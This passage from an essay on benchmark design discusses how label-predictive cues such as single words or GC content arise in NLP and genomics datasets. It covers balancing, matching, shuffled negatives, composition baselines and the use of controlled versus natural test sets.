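A feature here is usually the presence of a particular word. In film reviews, "amazing" usually appears in praise, but a competent reader knows it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning comes from how words combine, so a test of understanding should contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews. They apply this condition to every feature, while length matching applies it only to length.

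People who write or collect items break the condition easily. Suppose a collector throws out a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", because they seem odd. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Rejecting one in ten gives 52.6%, and rejecting half gives 66.7%. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't correct it.

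To find such features, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times a word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without any cue. The researchers applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so many would look unbalanced by chance. To account for this, the researchers set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5.

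| Appearances of the word | Share with one label | z | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 1.4 | No |
| 900 | 40% | 4.2 | No |
| 1,600 | 40% | 5.7 | Yes |
| 100 | 60% | 5.7 | Yes |

The test flagged very many words in SNLI. Some, such as "nobody", strongly predict one label. Others are common words with a slight imbalance, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for the "neither" label.

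A high z shows that an imbalance is real but doesn't measure its size. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time would raise a guesser's score very little, so designers also need a baseline that measures how much the cue helps. Models seem to pick up these associations in training. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. Single words are unnatural inputs, however, so the result doesn't show how much one word affects the model's judgment of a full sentence.

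Editing existing items can remove such cues if the edits change the label about half the time. In one set of yes-or-no reading questions, the edits changed the label at close to this rate, and most of the word cues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had cues about as strong as those in the originals. The lease designer who also swaps an unrelated page into the negative version follows the same principle.

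### A label that depends on two features

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single features can't remove every unwanted cue, because a model can also use combinations of features. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could still get all four phrases right by memorising the pairs, without learning what "not" does, and would then misjudge "not very good".

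The same thing can happen in a genome test. Suppose a designer has 200 sequences, distributed like this.

| | Low share of G and C | High share of G and C |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 other sequences | 50 phages |
| Long | 50 phages | 50 other sequences |

Phages make up half of the sequences overall and in every row and column. A rule based only on length scores 50%, as does one based only on the share of G and C (the GC content). A rule that uses both length and GC content scores 100%.

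Balancing the four cells would remove this cue, but SNLI's 28,000 words make about 392 million pairs and even more combinations of three. If every combination were balanced, each complete input would appear equally often with each label, and Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model could then learn nothing from the data. A test set balanced this way would also be useless, because the answer key would give conflicting answers for the same input. Any test with a valid key must therefore contain some combination of features that predicts the answer, and the designer has to decide which combinations count as the intended capability. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite work by Jacob Eisenstein that similarly concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

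Their second objection is that some simple associations are worth learning. If someone asks who the president of the United States is without giving a date, a sensible person names the current one. A dataset balanced to remove this association would discourage a model from learning a useful default.

Both objections concern training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some cues, and they recommend building larger test sets. Their objection about combinations applies fully to tests, but the one about defaults is weaker there because a test doesn't have to teach a system anything. Still, a test that makes every default useless will not reward a system for having good ones.

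Schwartz and Stanovsky's historical evidence is less conclusive. They describe an arms race in which designers filter out easy items and larger models soon solve the rest. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Models may have found subtler cues, as Schwartz and Stanovsky believe, but scores would also have risen if the models had improved at common sense.

A cue that is balanced across a whole dataset can still be unbalanced in part of it. *miRBench* is a benchmark on microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes by binding to their messenger RNA. It made each microRNA equally common among positive and negative items across the whole dataset, then set aside the items from one chromosome as the test set. So whenever the training items had extra positives for a microRNA, the test items had extra negatives. A classifier that saw only the microRNA learned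 the imbalance and scored an average precision of 0.39, below the 0.50 of random guessing. Designers should therefore check the balance in the portion they score.

### When base composition is part of the skill

Gardner and colleagues consider the "amazing" cue useful for a system that only has to sort film reviews, but misleading in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses feeling.

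GC content in PhageBench is a harder case. Gemini 3 Flash used it to name the right host family, and Hou and colleagues presented this as a success in which the model grounded its answer in the sequence. Much the same team took a different view in *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on shorter sequences. Gemini 3 Pro mistook a virus for a bacterium or similar organism because of its high GC content, and *GenomeQA* describes this as a shortcut that ignored how the genes were organised. The paper attributes 32% of the 200 errors it examined to relying too much on base composition.

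The two judgments may differ only because one answer was right and the other wrong. Whether an answer is right doesn't reliably show whether it came from a skill or a shortcut, because the same habit can produce both right and wrong answers.

In host prediction, there is a better biological reason to accept the cue. A phage reproduces using its host's DNA building blocks and protein-making machinery, so its composition drifts towards the host's over time. In *Computational approaches to predict bacteriophage–host relationships*, Edwards, McNair and colleagues (2015) measured how informative such signals are for 820 phages with known hosts.

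| Signal | Phages matched to the right host species |
|---|---|
| Longest identical stretch of DNA | 40.5% |
| Similar DNA sequences overall | 38.5% |
| Most similar counts of four-base strings | 17.2% |
| Most similar codon usage | 10.4% |

Codon usage is an organism's preference among the three-base codes that specify the same protein building block. The review *Phage bioinformatics tools* still lists it among the four signals used in host prediction, and Hou and colleagues name it as one of the signals their host task requires. Codon usage is an aspect of sequence composition, so by their own description, composition is part of the capability the task is meant to test.

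But Edwards and colleagues note that GC content alone discriminates poorly between hosts. It probably helps more in PhageBench, where a model chooses among only four bacterial groups. An expert would treat it as weak evidence and disregard it if the phage shared a long stretch of DNA with a different bacterium. Designers could test whether a model does the same by including phages whose composition resembles that of the wrong host. Some should be available, since dormant phages often differ in composition from the surrounding bacterial genome.

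### Matching on composition

Many genomics datasets remove the cue instead. *kmer-SVM*, which presents a program for finding regulatory DNA, calls it essential to match negative sequences to positive ones on GC content, length and the share of repetitive DNA. Otherwise, a program could separate the classes by these properties alone. The practice continues in *mLS-GKM* (2026), whose tests use 333 datasets with negatives matched to the positives on GC content and repeats.

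A designer can also shuffle each positive sequence while preserving its counts of two-base strings, which keeps length and GC content exactly the same. Long and colleagues did this for yes-or-no questions about splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's copy. Six language models scored between 47.6% and 54.4%, close to the 50% chance level. The same models scored 57.0% to 78.8% on yes-or-no questions about whether a sequence came from a virus, a simple cell or a complex organism, where composition was free to vary. The gap is consistent with models depending on composition, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

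Cheng and Zhang (2026) kept the biology the same in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, which studied promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. An element rich in A and T can make up for a damaged promoter, but only in the right position. The paper measured how often five DNA models, trained on genomes instead of text, rated a repaired promoter as more natural than two kinds of control.

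| System | Repaired rated above damaged | Repaired rated above scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% |
| Evo2-1B | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% |
| Simple model that knows the positions | 100% | 98% |

The scrambled control has the same bases as the repaired promoter but with the element in the wrong place. HyenaDNA was the only DNA model clearly above chance in the first comparison, and its advantage vanished in the second. With only 50 scrambled sequences, the DNA models' figures in the last column each have a margin of error of about 14 points, so none differs reliably from 50%. The simple model has about 100 parameters, and its success shows that the test is solvable. Cheng and Zhang built the correct positions into it, but a version given only the elements' relative order and spacing still reached 92%.

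Shuffled negatives can introduce a new cue. In *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020) trained models to distinguish active regulatory DNA from either shuffled sequences or real sequences with similar GC content. The models trained on shuffled negatives did better on held-out data of the same kind, but worse at identifying regions active in only one cell type and at predicting measured activity. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to recognise artificial DNA. Real negatives avoid this problem, although some may be unlabelled active regions.

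### Leaving composition free

Designers who keep the natural variation can report results by composition, which can reveal biases that are not visible in the overall figures. In *Negative dataset selection impacts machine learning-based predictors for multiple bacterial species promoters*, the best model recognised 77% of promoters and correctly rejected 87% of other sequences overall. For *Acinetobacter baumannii*, the species with the lowest GC content, it recognised 97% of promoters but correctly rejected only 75% of other sequences. For some species with high GC content, it correctly rejected more than 91% of non-promoters. The model apparently leaned towards calling AT-rich DNA a promoter.

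Scoring PhageBench separately by GC content wouldn't rule out a shortcut. If most phages with a high GC content infect the same few host families, a model could score well in that group by always choosing one of those families. Selecting phages so that their GC distribution is the same for every host would be worse, because it would favour phages whose GC content is unusual for their host.

A more useful experiment would change only the wrong options. Each phage would appear in two questions, one with randomly chosen hosts as wrong options and one with hosts of similar GC content. If Gemini 3 Flash kept its score of 62.50% in the second version, it would have to be using more than GC content. A fall towards 25% would suggest that GC content explained most of its success, though bacteria with similar GC content may also be harder to tell apart for other reasons.

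### Measuring what a model adds

Researchers can also leave the cue in place and ask how much a model contributes beyond it. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, did this for five DNA models on 57 datasets. Their baseline was a classifier that saw only how often each of the 4,096 possible six-base strings occurred. They trained a second classifier on these counts together with a model's internal representation of the sequence, and compared the two on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

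$$\Delta = \text{MCC}(\text{counts} + \text{model}) - \text{MCC}(\text{counts})$$

| Model | Datasets where counts alone beat the model alone | Average Δ | Datasets improved by adding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 | −0.075 | 8 |

Simple counts beat three of the five models on most datasets, and only NTv3 added much to the counts. NTv3 also lost the most when the researchers shuffled the sequences while preserving every six-base count. Average MCC fell by 0.079 for NTv3 and 0.030 for HyenaDNA, even with a retrained classifier. HyenaDNA therefore responds to base order, but on average it adds nothing to the counts.

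A negative Δ doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing beyond composition, since extra inputs can make a classifier worse. Civale and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the models, and fine-tuning might have changed the results. For a chatbot that returns only an answer, a designer could make the same comparison by adding that answer to the composition counts.

### Controlled and natural test sets

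Removing informative cues makes a test less like the job. Only 1.9% of the viral sequences that Nayfach and colleagues graded were complete genomes, compared with 25% in PhageBench's completeness task. Suppose a sequence has a feature that is 20 times as common in complete genomes as in incomplete ones. In the natural collection, the chance that it is complete is

$$\frac{0.019 \times 20}{0.019 \times 20 + 0.981} \approx 28\%$$

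A careful biologist would call the sequence incomplete in practice, where fragments are common, but complete in the balanced test, where the probability that it is complete is 87%. A model that has learned to expect fragments will therefore lose points on the balanced test, even though that expectation would make it more accurate in practice.

One response is to report results on a controlled test set and a natural one side by side. *From genomic signals to prediction tools* (Shang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this for programs that predict phage hosts. One of its test sets comes from a curated database, which Hou and colleagues also used for PhageBench. The other comes from environmental samples where a laboratory method had linked phage DNA to the DNA of nearby bacteria. No program was best in every setting. Some did well on both sets, while others excelled only in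 particular contexts, so a single set would have given a misleading ranking.

However, the curated set isn't controlled for shortcuts, and the two sets differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The software security results are more informative. CodeBERT looked competent on a natural mix of functions, but when Bian and colleagues tested it on pairs, it usually ranked the repaired version as more dangerous. *Variable structure motifs for transcription factor binding sites* gives another reason to use several sets. Its tests used three kinds of negative sequence because each had its own bias, and the results for individual datasets depended on which kind the researchers chose.

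The alternative is to use one natural set and adjust the results statistically, as Civale and colleagues did in their comparison. This keeps every item and takes much less work than building a second test. Their ranking of the models also held when they replaced the classifier with two other types. But an adjustment covers only the cues that researchers measure, and the result depends on how they measure them. For example, counts of six-base strings beat NTv3 on 13 datasets, but on 20 when the researchers picked the best string length for each dataset afterwards. Adjustment also fails when the cue and the label always occur together. If every phage of one host had a high GC content and no other phage did, no calculation could show whether a model had recognised the host or only the GC content.

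Two test sets are the better choice when designers can build a fair controlled version, because one score then shows how well the system does without the cue and the other shows how well it does in conditions like those in real use. Adjustment is more useful when control would distort the task, as matching phages of different hosts on composition would. In the completeness task, matching lengths forces the original genomes to differ in size, so it would be useful to add a natural set with a reported length-only baseline alongside the balanced one.
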